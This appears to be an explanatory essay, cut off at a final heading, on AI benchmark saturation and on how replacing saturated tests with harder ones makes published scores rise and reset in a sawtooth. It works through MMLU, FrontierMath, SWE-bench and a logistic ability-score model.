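# Rebasing after benchmark saturation and the sawtooth impression of AI progress

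## What benchmarks are and why they get replaced

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmark results have influenced funding and attention for decades. In the Quanta Magazine article *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), John Pavlus links the long slump in AI research after 1987 partly to a speech benchmark on which the most advanced AI failed to beat simple statistical methods. He links the revival to a 2012 result on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

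When the best systems come close to full marks on a benchmark, researchers write a harder one, and the same systems score far lower on it. The publicly reported score falls, although no system got worse. Over several generations of tests, published scores climb, drop when the test changes, and climb again in a sawtooth pattern. This pattern could lead people who follow AI mainly through such scores to see rapid progress as ordinary.

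### From a question to a score

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems from OpenAI. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to work out how many each person gets. Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. An AI system writes out its working and ends with a number. A program compares only that number with the stored answer, so a faulty method that happens to produce 6 gets full credit. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) sets aside about 1,000 of the problems as the test, so a system with 830 right answers scores about 83%.

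MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. One easy question is how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the options (the answer is 76, since both ends count). In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) took the letter from A to D to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, without having it write an explanation. They reported the percentage correct over some 14,000 questions.

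A score also depends on the conditions of the test. Cobbe and colleagues let their models use a calculator on GSM8K, whereas the models evaluated in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) had to do the arithmetic themselves. The score of one of Cobbe and colleagues' smaller models fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final number. Two published scores for one model on one benchmark can therefore differ without either being wrong.

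### Floor, ceiling and saturation

Someone who picks at random among four options will get about a quarter of the questions right. This is the guessing baseline, and for MMLU it is 25%. On GSM8K, where the system has to produce a number of its own, it is close to zero. The baseline lifts every score above it as well. Suppose a system knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks blindly among *m* options on the rest. Its expected score is

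*k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*.

With *k* at one half, that gives 62.5% when there are four options and 55% when there are ten, for exactly the same knowledge.

A benchmark's floor is the lowest score it can register, and differences in ability below it do not show. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this when they tested GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, on MMLU. The three smaller versions, which had from 2.7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what random guessing would score. Only the largest version scored well above that, at 43.9%. On earlier tests, the same models had improved more steadily with size. The floor problem also influenced the design of GSM8K, because Cobbe and colleagues judged MATH, an existing set of harder competition problems, too difficult for measuring the progress of the models they had.

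A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score it can register, usually somewhat below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty and concludes that no honest score can go much above 93%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, says that a benchmark separates two systems only while both are in the middle of its range, and that AI systems now pass through the middle quickly.

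A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The top systems' scores must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. When the top scores cluster well below that level, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. They concede that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice, because good estimates of the noise and of the true ceiling are rare.

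GSM8K's test set has 1,000 problems, so a lead of half a percentage point is five problems. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems contain serious errors, which would allow for almost 20 in the test set. The ranking of two top systems could depend on which one happens to reproduce mistakes in the answer key.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because if a test validly measures some task, many systems scoring at its ceiling may mean that AI has mastered the task. They are concerned about the other case, in which the systems still differ but the test can no longer measure the difference.

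### The succession of tests

MMLU itself replaced older benchmarks. Systems had matched human scores on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language exercises, within a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020 to cover specialised knowledge that people have to study for, and expected it to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". GSM8K followed in October 2021 to diagnose why large models struggled with multi-step reasoning. In June 2024, *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt MMLU with more reasoning and up to ten options per question. Later that year, Epoch AI's FrontierMath introduced original mathematics problems that take a specialist hours or days. Because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) then collected 2,500 expert questions in over a hundred subjects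 for *Humanity's Last Exam*, which they intended to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind".

Every such switch is a case of rebasing, which means replacing the tests, weights or reference point behind a published score, so that the same system gets a different number. The weights are those a publisher uses to average several tests into one index. Rebasing does not require a new test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems and in June 2026 released a second version, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. It keeps the first version on a separate page because scores on the two are not interchangeable.

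News reports usually cite the frontier score, the best score any available system has on a benchmark or index at a given date. This score drops when the publisher rebases to harder material. The publisher can hide the drop by rescoring older systems under the new version and redrawing the whole chart as a restated series, which shows no break.

The usual remedy for saturation is to replace the tasks, but *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) argues that the problem is often the scoring. Hu rescored existing runs of eight benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work such as programming, and found that much of the apparent saturation came from recording each run only as a pass or fail. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the top ten agents have different contest scores but tie when graded on whether they beat the median human. In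 another test, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity, which the pass-or-fail grades left out. When a task produces such a quantity, partial credit would keep an old benchmark useful for longer and so postpone the drop in scores that comes when a harder one replaces it. Partial credit helps less with questions whose answers are either right or wrong, as in MMLU.

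### Ranking today's systems and tracking change

A company choosing between two models in June 2024 needed to know which was better, regardless of how much either had improved since 2020. Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a 2024 score to mean the same as a 2020 score. Replacing a benchmark with a new test therefore helps with ranking models but makes it harder to track change.

MMLU-Pro gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo lower scores than MMLU did, but it was clearly better for ranking them. On MMLU, GPT-4o scored 87.4%, one point ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. Wang and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions alone could change MMLU scores by four to five points, so a buyer could learn little from a one-point lead. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o led by nine points, 72.6% to 63.7%, and the effect of wording fell to about two points.

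The move to the new benchmark interrupted the tracking of progress. GPT-4o lost almost 15 points, so a line from its old score to its new one would show a sharp drop in a model that nobody had altered. The lower chance of guessing correctly explains little of the loss, since a system that scored 87.4% with four options would still be expected to score about 85% with ten. Most of the rest comes from harder questions and more tempting wrong answers. No simple correction removes that effect because the loss differs between models; GPT-4 Turbo lost about 23 points.

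Older evidence from image recognition supports the same conclusion. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2019 experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by the original method. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for all the models, but their order stayed almost exactly the same. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes from such results that rankings carry over from one dataset to another but absolute scores do not, even when the datasets are similar.

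Koyejo and Hardt both qualify the finding. Koyejo notes that the order can fail to hold when some developers train their models towards the test and others don't. Hardt adds that on benchmarks that pool many tasks, as language model benchmarks commonly do, just adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leaders. So a new test ranks today's systems more clearly than a saturated one, but not necessarily correctly.

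People who test schoolchildren have faced this conflict for much longer. Ho (2022) calls it an apparent paradox in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, a paper for the board that oversees the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main US national school assessment. Measuring change requires a constant test, but what pupils learn keeps changing, so a constant test gradually stops measuring it. NAEP dealt with this by running two programmes. Its main assessment changes with classroom practice, which is acknowledged to weaken comparisons over time. Its long-term trend assessment keeps the same framework and questions, and NAEP gave the mathematics version to children aged 9, 13 and 17 eleven times, starting in 1973.

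AI developers could copy the arrangement by running every new model on MMLU as well as on the benchmarks that replaced it, but this would not help much. Each cohort of nine-year-olds starts school afresh, so a fixed test stays within range for decades, whereas successive AI models get close to the maximum score and stay there. Lee reports that companies have stopped publishing MMLU scores, presumably because the scores have stopped rising. If they had continued, the chart would show a plateau, which is about as misleading as a drop. Lee also sees no obvious way to compare scores across different benchmarks, and attempts to do so by estimating one scale from many tests rely on assumptions of their own.

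### The claim in three links

The idea that this cycle dulls people's sense of how fast AI is moving joins three statements, any one of which could fail while the other two hold:

1. Replacement tests start low.
2. Readers take the low start as progress beginning again.
3. That reading makes rapid progress feel ordinary.

In published scores so far, some replacement benchmarks start much lower than others. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, down from its MMLU score, but only 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam. That low start was partly deliberate, since Phan and colleagues rejected questions that leading models could already answer. They also warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The public may not see a low start at all, since a publisher can restate the series.

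Benchmark data cannot show how readers interpret a low score. Some coverage certainly suggests that progress has begun again. Sandle (2026), in *AI has passed the test but not the exam*, contrasts the tests that AI has passed with Humanity's Last Exam, presented as the one that matters. A headline like that is evidence of how writers present the results, but only weak evidence of what readers conclude. Readers might also conclude the opposite. Pavlus writes that new benchmarks now "get created and solved with clockwork regularity", and a reader could well decide from this that AI is moving alarmingly fast, because tests meant to last keep being solved.

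The last statement concerns normalization, in which people come to see as ordinary what would once have alarmed or impressed them. This could have other causes. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may get used to it without ever seeing a benchmark score, so a calm public would not by itself show that benchmarks are responsible. A better test would present the same years of progress to two groups, as a series of resets to one and as a continuous line to the other, and compare how remarkable each group found them.

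## How benchmarks fill up and why their successors start low

When one benchmark replaces another, the drop in the published score depends on how close the best systems had come to the old test's ceiling and how the new test's designers chose its questions.

### How many benchmarks are full

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks to see how common saturation is. They drew candidates from widely cited papers and from 61 reports that developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published between January 2022 and November 2025. A benchmark taken from the reports had to appear in at least five of them. Every benchmark needed a clear scoring rule and a reasonably current leaderboard. The benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old.

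For each benchmark they calculated a saturation index from the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, both as fractions of full marks. Even two equally able systems will rarely get identical scores, because a test contains only a sample of the questions it could have contained. The standard error of the difference estimates how far apart chance alone might put them:

SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *N* )

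Normally *N* is the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number instead, which makes the error larger. The index is then

exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE.

The saturation index equals 1 when the first and fifth systems have equal scores, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

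One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, lists a best GPQA score of 96.0% and a fifth-best of 93.7%, a gap of four or five questions. If *N* is about 14, the square root of 198, the standard error is 8.3 points and the index is 0.93. If *N* is 198, the standard error is 2.2 points and the index is 0.34.

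Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest tests would look unsaturated almost regardless of the top scores. The square root also makes rough allowance for noise other than sampling error. On MMLU, sampling error is only about a quarter of a point, far less than the effect of rewording the instructions. But the results are sensitive to this choice. When they recalculated the index with the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five bands from very low to very high.

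By the main version of the index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The count would be lower if the index used the full number of questions. It also includes some benchmarks where scores have stagnated below the ceiling, because the formula doesn't account for the ceiling. Five systems bunched at 40% get as high an index as five bunched at 98%, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

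Older benchmarks are somewhat more likely to be saturated: 54.5% of those more than five years old are, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, though the trend is not statistically significant. The figure for young benchmarks matters more for the sawtooth, because if two in five widely used tests saturate within two years, publishers have to switch often.

### What keeps a benchmark useful for longer

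Designers have tried several ways to slow saturation, including keeping test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the result can't rule out a sizeable benefit, but privacy is unlikely to prevent saturation because the private benchmarks were saturating too. Open-ended answers did not help noticeably either, in a much better balanced comparison of 28 multiple-choice or similar benchmarks with 31 open-ended ones.

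Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula gives a lower index for the same gap between systems when *N* is larger. Using larger tests is still useful advice, because more questions make small differences easier to detect.

Expert curation looked more promising. Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age, although Akhtar and colleagues caution that the groups differed in age, which makes the effect of curation hard to isolate. Their example of a benchmark that remained unsaturated after long exposure is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which a system has to infer a rule from a few examples. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, however, all five systems with a score on the first version of ARC-AGI are between 97.5% and 98.5%, so expert curation may have delayed saturation by only a few years.

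A full benchmark can still hold information that the scores leave out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs and other institutions, used questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. A language model compared pairs of written records of how newer models solved those questions, with only the correct solutions included. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions. The error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that gave every newer model the average ability of the earlier ones.

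The method worked worst when it was most needed. It failed to beat the baseline in four of ten test periods in mathematics and science. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. A tracker that relied on such judgments to extend an old benchmark could therefore have missed a sudden improvement.

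### Why the ceiling can lie well below 100%

Broken tasks, like mistakes in the answer key, can keep scores well below full marks, because a system can do the task correctly and still fail it. The highest score that correct work can earn is called the benchmark's noise ceiling.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source software projects. A system reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and it passes if the new code succeeds on hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 to remove impossible tasks from an earlier benchmark, and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least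 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. Multiplying the two shares gives about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved every task properly would score at most about 84%. Progress had slowed about three points below that limit. Anyone who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that AI was getting better at programming more slowly.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, and they take longer than the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are all in Python. The frontier score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited that benchmark as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for each one, and a researcher, who made the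 final decision, judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

The best system had already scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so the figure of about 70% left after subtracting the faulty tasks is not a noise ceiling. Only some of the faults make a task harder to pass. OpenAI found tests that require details the instructions never mention, instructions that leave out requirements, and instructions that mislead, all of which cause good work to fail. It also found tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes.

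A score of 80.3% means about 587 passed tasks. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks were sound, at least 105 of those passes came on broken tasks. By the more lenient count of 200 broken tasks, at least 56 did. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers most often chose insufficient checking as the fault, which is too few to account for all 105 passes. Some systems must have passed tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing the expected details or remembering the original fix. A score above 70% therefore depends partly on something other than programming ability, and the last ten points of the climb are weak evidence of improvement.

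FrontierMath's errors may have made AI's prospects in mathematics look worse than they were. In October 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI combined many runs by different models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. He estimated that this share would level off below 70% no matter how many times the same models were run. The audit described in the first section later found errors in 42% of the original problems, which leaves 58% sound. The near match between 57% and 58% could be a coincidence, since an error does not always make a problem unsolvable. Still, some of the problems that seemed out of reach in 2025 were wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that rebasing to the corrected version raised scores across the board and left rankings similar.

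### Questions chosen because models fail them

Scores on a replacement test usually start low because its designers look for questions that current systems get wrong. A test on which the best system already scores 80% would leave little room for improvement. Some designers run candidate questions through current systems and discard those the systems answer correctly.

Keeping only the questions that a system failed lowers even that system's own score. Suppose a designer has 1,000 questions. A system always solves 400 of them, solves another 200 half of the time, and never solves the remaining 400. On a first run it gets about 500 right. The designer keeps the 500 it failed, including about 100 that it solves half of the time. When the same system takes the new test, it gets about 50 of the 500 right, or 10%. Its score has fallen from 50% to 10% although its ability is the same. In general,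 if *p* is the system's chance of solving a question, its expected score on the filtered test is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the sum of (1 − *p*), with both sums taken over the original questions.

The size of the drop depends on which models the designers use to filter questions and how strict the filter is. Wang and colleagues used a mild filter for MMLU-Pro, removing a question if more than four of eight small, openly available models answered it correctly. Larger models such as GPT-4o could still solve most of what remained. Phan and colleagues used a much stricter filter for Humanity's Last Exam. They tested each submitted question on several of the best models of the time, including GPT-4o, and a question with an exact answer went forward only if all of them failed. For multiple-choice questions they allowed one model to succeed, since it might have guessed. About 13,000 of more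 than 70,000 attempted submissions reached human reviewers. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% on the finished exam is therefore close to what the filter guaranteed and is a poor measure of how much GPT-4o knew.

Filtering can also inflate the first gains on a new test. The filter keeps questions that a particular group of models got wrong, including some they missed by chance. A later model with the same overall ability but different gaps in its knowledge will do better on them. This may explain some of the early rise on Humanity's Last Exam, but measuring how much would require testing new models on the rejected questions as well.

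Epoch AI describes FrontierMath's difficulty in terms of human effort. That standard stays the same as AI improves, so it does not guarantee that models will score low. Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, was nearly impossible for models in mid-2025, but Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version in June 2026.

Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark guarantees a low start by including only unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selected 68 problems, all still open in August 2026, from 652 on a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. AI had already solved several other Erdős problems, which were among the first open problems in mathematics that it solved, according to Epoch AI's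 *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), but the benchmark excludes them. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems, and the four other systems tested scored zero.

### How low successors start

Not every new benchmark starts near zero. The table below lists systems tested on both an older benchmark and a newer, harder one. The SWE-bench row comes from *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), published by the news aggregator Whale Alert, which gives rounded figures without model names. Its SWE-bench Pro figure agrees with the 23.3% starting point that OpenAI reports.

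| System | Older test | Newer test | Points lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MMLU, 87.4% | MMLU-Pro, 72.6% | 15 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo | MMLU, 86.4% | MMLU-Pro, 63.7% | 23 | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPQA Diamond, 93.7% | Humanity's Last Exam, 65.0% | 29 | OpenAI |
| Leading models | SWE-bench Verified, about 70% | SWE-bench Pro, about 23% | 47 | Whale Alert |
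| Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2, 90.4% | ARC-AGI-3, 30.2% | 60 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2, 92.5% | ARC-AGI-3, 7.8% | 85 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | MMLU, 87.4% | Humanity's Last Exam, 2.7% | 85 | Wang and colleagues; Phan and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Tier 4, 97.6% | FrontierMath Erdős, 3% | 95 | OpenAI; Adamczewski and Bloom |

Humanity's Last Exam appears twice because the size of the drop depends on when someone measures it. GPT-4o was one of the models used to filter the exam's questions. Claude Fable 5.1 took the exam more than a year and a half after its publication, with tools such as web search, and its score dropped much less between the old test and the new one. That score is useful for comparing the two tests today, but it isn't a starting score.

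The pairs are also only roughly comparable, because they differ in tools, budgets and the software that connects a model to the test. These differences can matter more than the change of benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles of the first two versions with unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra using OpenAI's own connecting software. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which makes the test, reports 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up. The 37-point difference is more than twice the drop in GPT-4o's score from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. A chart that took one ARC-AGI-3 score from each source could show a steep rise or fall for a single model.

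Even with those reservations, the score drops range from 15 points to about 95, and much of the spread comes from how the benchmarks were designed. MMLU-Pro reused MMLU questions and had a weak filter. Humanity's Last Exam had new questions and a strict filter, and FrontierMath Erdős consists entirely of problems that nobody had solved. A reader who saw a published score fall to 3% could not tell from the number alone whether AI had a long way to go or the designers had left out everything it could do.

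### Two climbs from near zero

A benchmark may not last even if scores on it start low. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, two of them public, and scored systems on the other 48. The best score at launch was about 5%, or two or three problems, according to the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% the same month. Technical errors affected eight of its 48 attempts, and most of those counted as wrong. With scores this low, a few such errors could have hidden most of the difference between two systems.

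Later in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In November, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text models could use per problem tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching it, and reran some recent models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 19%. After further gains, GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 38% in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

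OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. The results so far show no sign of one. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. With so few problems, a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole benchmark. The corrected version followed on June 12. In Tier 4 Epoch AI repaired 12 problems and removed seven, which left 41 private ones. Claude Fable 5 led with 88%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (40 out of 41). According to 量子位, AI systems have now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

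Scores rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, but the first and last scores are on different sets of questions. A rough calculation shows how much the correction could have contributed. If all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 private ones, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 solutions were all to sound problems, it solved 18 of 29 sound problems, or 62%. Solving the repaired problems at the same rate would have raised its score from 38% to about 62% with no change in the model. On these assumptions, roughly half of the 50-point jump to Claude Fable 5's score came from the correction and the rest from better models. The correction's true share could be larger or smaller, but the improvement from better models was still very fast.

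Humanity's Last Exam has filled more slowly. GPT-4o scored 2.7% at the start of 2025. By September 2026, the highest score in OpenAI's table was 65.0%, from Claude Fable 5.1, while GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly saturated Tier 4, scored 57.2%. Some of the rise comes from tools, which GPT-4o did not have. It is also unclear how much room is left. If the exam's answer key contained errors at a rate close to that of the first FrontierMath, 65% would already be above its noise ceiling.

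Four years after GPT-3 was tested on MMLU, GPT-4o still scored below 90% on it. Scores on Tier 4 started about 40 points lower than on MMLU, but the test was saturated in little more than a year. Benchmarks have saturated sooner even though designers have made them much harder to begin with.

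## The same progress drawn three ways

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose slowly at first, then jumped, and levelled off near full marks. Systems that improved at a constant rate would produce much the same curve, because scores are highly sensitive to differences in ability only in the middle of a test's range. The scores alone therefore don't show that AI's ability started slowly, surged and then stalled.

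### From ability to score

A short formula connects ability to score in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. (Anson Ho, the first author, works at Epoch AI and is not the Ho who wrote about NAEP.)

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the system's ability as a single number, *D* is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is the test's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the system scores 50%. The score approaches 100% when ability is well above difficulty and zero when it is well below.

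The slope determines how fast the score changes in between. With a slope of 0.2, each 3.5-point gain in ability doubles the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A system at 50% has one right answer for each wrong one. Four gains of 3.5 points take it to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The first gain adds 17 percentage points to the score and the fourth adds five, although ability grew by the same amount each time.

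A test is steep when its questions are all about equally hard. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that such a test separates systems sharply, but only in a narrow range of ability. A test of mixed difficulty covers a wide range but has few questions at each level, which makes its results noisier.

The formula assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, but guessing raises the floor and faulty answer keys lower the ceiling. With those limits, the difficulty marks the point halfway between floor and ceiling, which would be about 59% on MMLU. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shape with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores they had held back about as well. With straight lines, each climb would lose its gentle start and finish, but scores would still drop whenever a harder test replaced an easier one. Real records are less smooth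 than either version. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) distinguishes several patterns in the best scores on individual benchmarks and reports unforeseen bursts of improvement.

### A steady climb on three tests

The following stylised example uses invented numbers similar in size to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates using the approach of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 on that index and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

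Suppose the ability of the best system rises by 15 points every year. Three tests have difficulties of 130, 160 and 190, each with a slope of 0.2. A publisher reports the best score on one test at a time and moves to the next as soon as that score reaches 95%.

A score of 95% means 19 right answers for each wrong one. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, and dividing it by the slope gives 14.7, so the best system reaches 95% when its ability is 14.7 points above the test's difficulty. The publisher therefore drops the first test when ability reaches 144.7. The second test has a difficulty of 160, which is 15.3 points above the system's ability, so the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(3.06)), or about 4.5%. On the day of the switch, the published score falls from 95% to about 4.5% with no change in the system.

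Half a year later the best system scores 17% on the new test. Over the next three half-years the best score rises to 49%, 81% and then 95%, and the publisher switches tests again. The table starts at an ability of 114.7 so that scores on the first test also start at 4.5%. It adds a second case in which ability rises twice as fast.

| Years elapsed | Ability, rising 15 a year | Published score | Ability, rising 30 a year | Published score |
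|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114.7 | 4.5% | 114.7 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 122.2 | 17% | 129.7 | 49% |
| 1 | 129.7 | 49% | 144.7 | 95%, then 4.5% |
| 1.5 | 137.2 | 81% | 159.7 | 49% |
| 2 | 144.7 | 95%, then 4.5% | 174.7 | 95%, then 4.5% |
| 2.5 | 152.2 | 17% | 189.7 | 49% |
| 3 | 159.7 | 49% | 204.7 | 95% |

In the slower case, the published score gains 13, 31, 32 and 14 points in successive half-years, while ability gains 7.5 points each time. Anyone who compared the last two half-years would conclude that progress had more than halved. The score's growth rate varies even more within the half-years, from 75 points a year in the middle of the test to about 14 points a year just before the publisher drops it.

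### Doubling the pace

When ability rises by 30 points a year, the score still climbs from 4.5% to 95% and falls back to 4.5%. The only difference is that each climb takes one year instead of two. Two short expressions show why. If each test is Δ points harder than the last, and ability grows by *r* points a year, then:

- the best system's score on the first day of a new test is 1/(1 + exp(*a*Δ)/19);
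- the time between resets is Δ/*r*.

The rate of progress, *r*, appears only in the second expression, so it affects the spacing of the resets but not the height of the teeth. The height depends on the slope and on how much harder each test is, and can't be used to judge how fast AI is improving.

The average published score does not distinguish the two rates either. It is about 49% over a full climb at both, so checking the frontier score on random dates would give the same mix of high and low numbers for both. Comparing scores on a single date can even make the slower systems look more capable. One year into the example, they score 49%, while the faster ones score 4.5% because they have just moved to a new test.

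The sawtooth keeps its height only if new tests get harder as fast as systems improve. Ho and colleagues simulated a case in which ability starts rising faster while the difficulty of new tests keeps rising at the old rate. Something similar would happen in the stylised example if designers published a new test every two years, each 30 points harder than the last, and ability rose by 30 points a year. The best system would already score 95% on the second test when it appeared, and almost 100% on the third. The acceleration would make the sawtooth vanish. In practice, designers aim new tests at the best current systems, which preserves the sawtooth.

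### Why the spacing of resets misleads

The height of the line doesn't measure pace, and the number of resets does so only under certain conditions. In the stylised example, two resets a year would mean faster progress than one, but only because all three tests have the same slope and the difficulty always rises by 30 points. Ho and colleagues warn that a quick succession of saturated benchmarks can mislead, because neither slopes nor relative difficulties can be read off ordinary scores.

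The difficulty gaps between real tests vary widely. If every test had a slope of 0.2 and guessing played no part, GPT-4o's drop in score from MMLU to MMLU-Pro would imply a difficulty gap of about 5 points, and GPT-6 Astra's drop from FrontierMath Tier 4 to FrontierMath Erdős would imply a gap of about 36. If ability rose 15 points a year, it would cover the smaller gap in four months and the larger one in almost two and a half years. A publisher that made both switches would record one very short interval and one long one, and a reader could mistake the difference for a slowdown.

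Benchmarks also differ in slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A system needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. If ability rises 15 points a year, that takes less than 11 months on ARC-AGI and more than two years on WeirdML. The same systems would seem to progress more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI, even though the two tests have the same estimated difficulty.

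Errors of this kind could also hide a real acceleration. If ability rose by 30 points a year and designers made each test 60 points harder than the last, resets would still come every two years, as in the slower case. The published score would stay below 5% for the first year after each switch and then climb to 95% in the second. A reader who saw only the dates of the resets would miss the doubled rate of progress, and one who checked the score during the first year might conclude that progress had stopped.

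### The current test alone

Plotting only the test currently in use produces the sawtooth. The advantages of this plot are that it uses the test that best separates today's systems and that every point is a measured score. A reader can look up the questions and see what a system scoring 49% gets right.

Its weakness is that the vertical axis changes meaning at every reset, and nothing on the chart shows this. In the stylised example, a score of 49% stands for an ability of about 130 in the first year, 160 in the third and 190 in the fifth.

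### All tests against a human baseline

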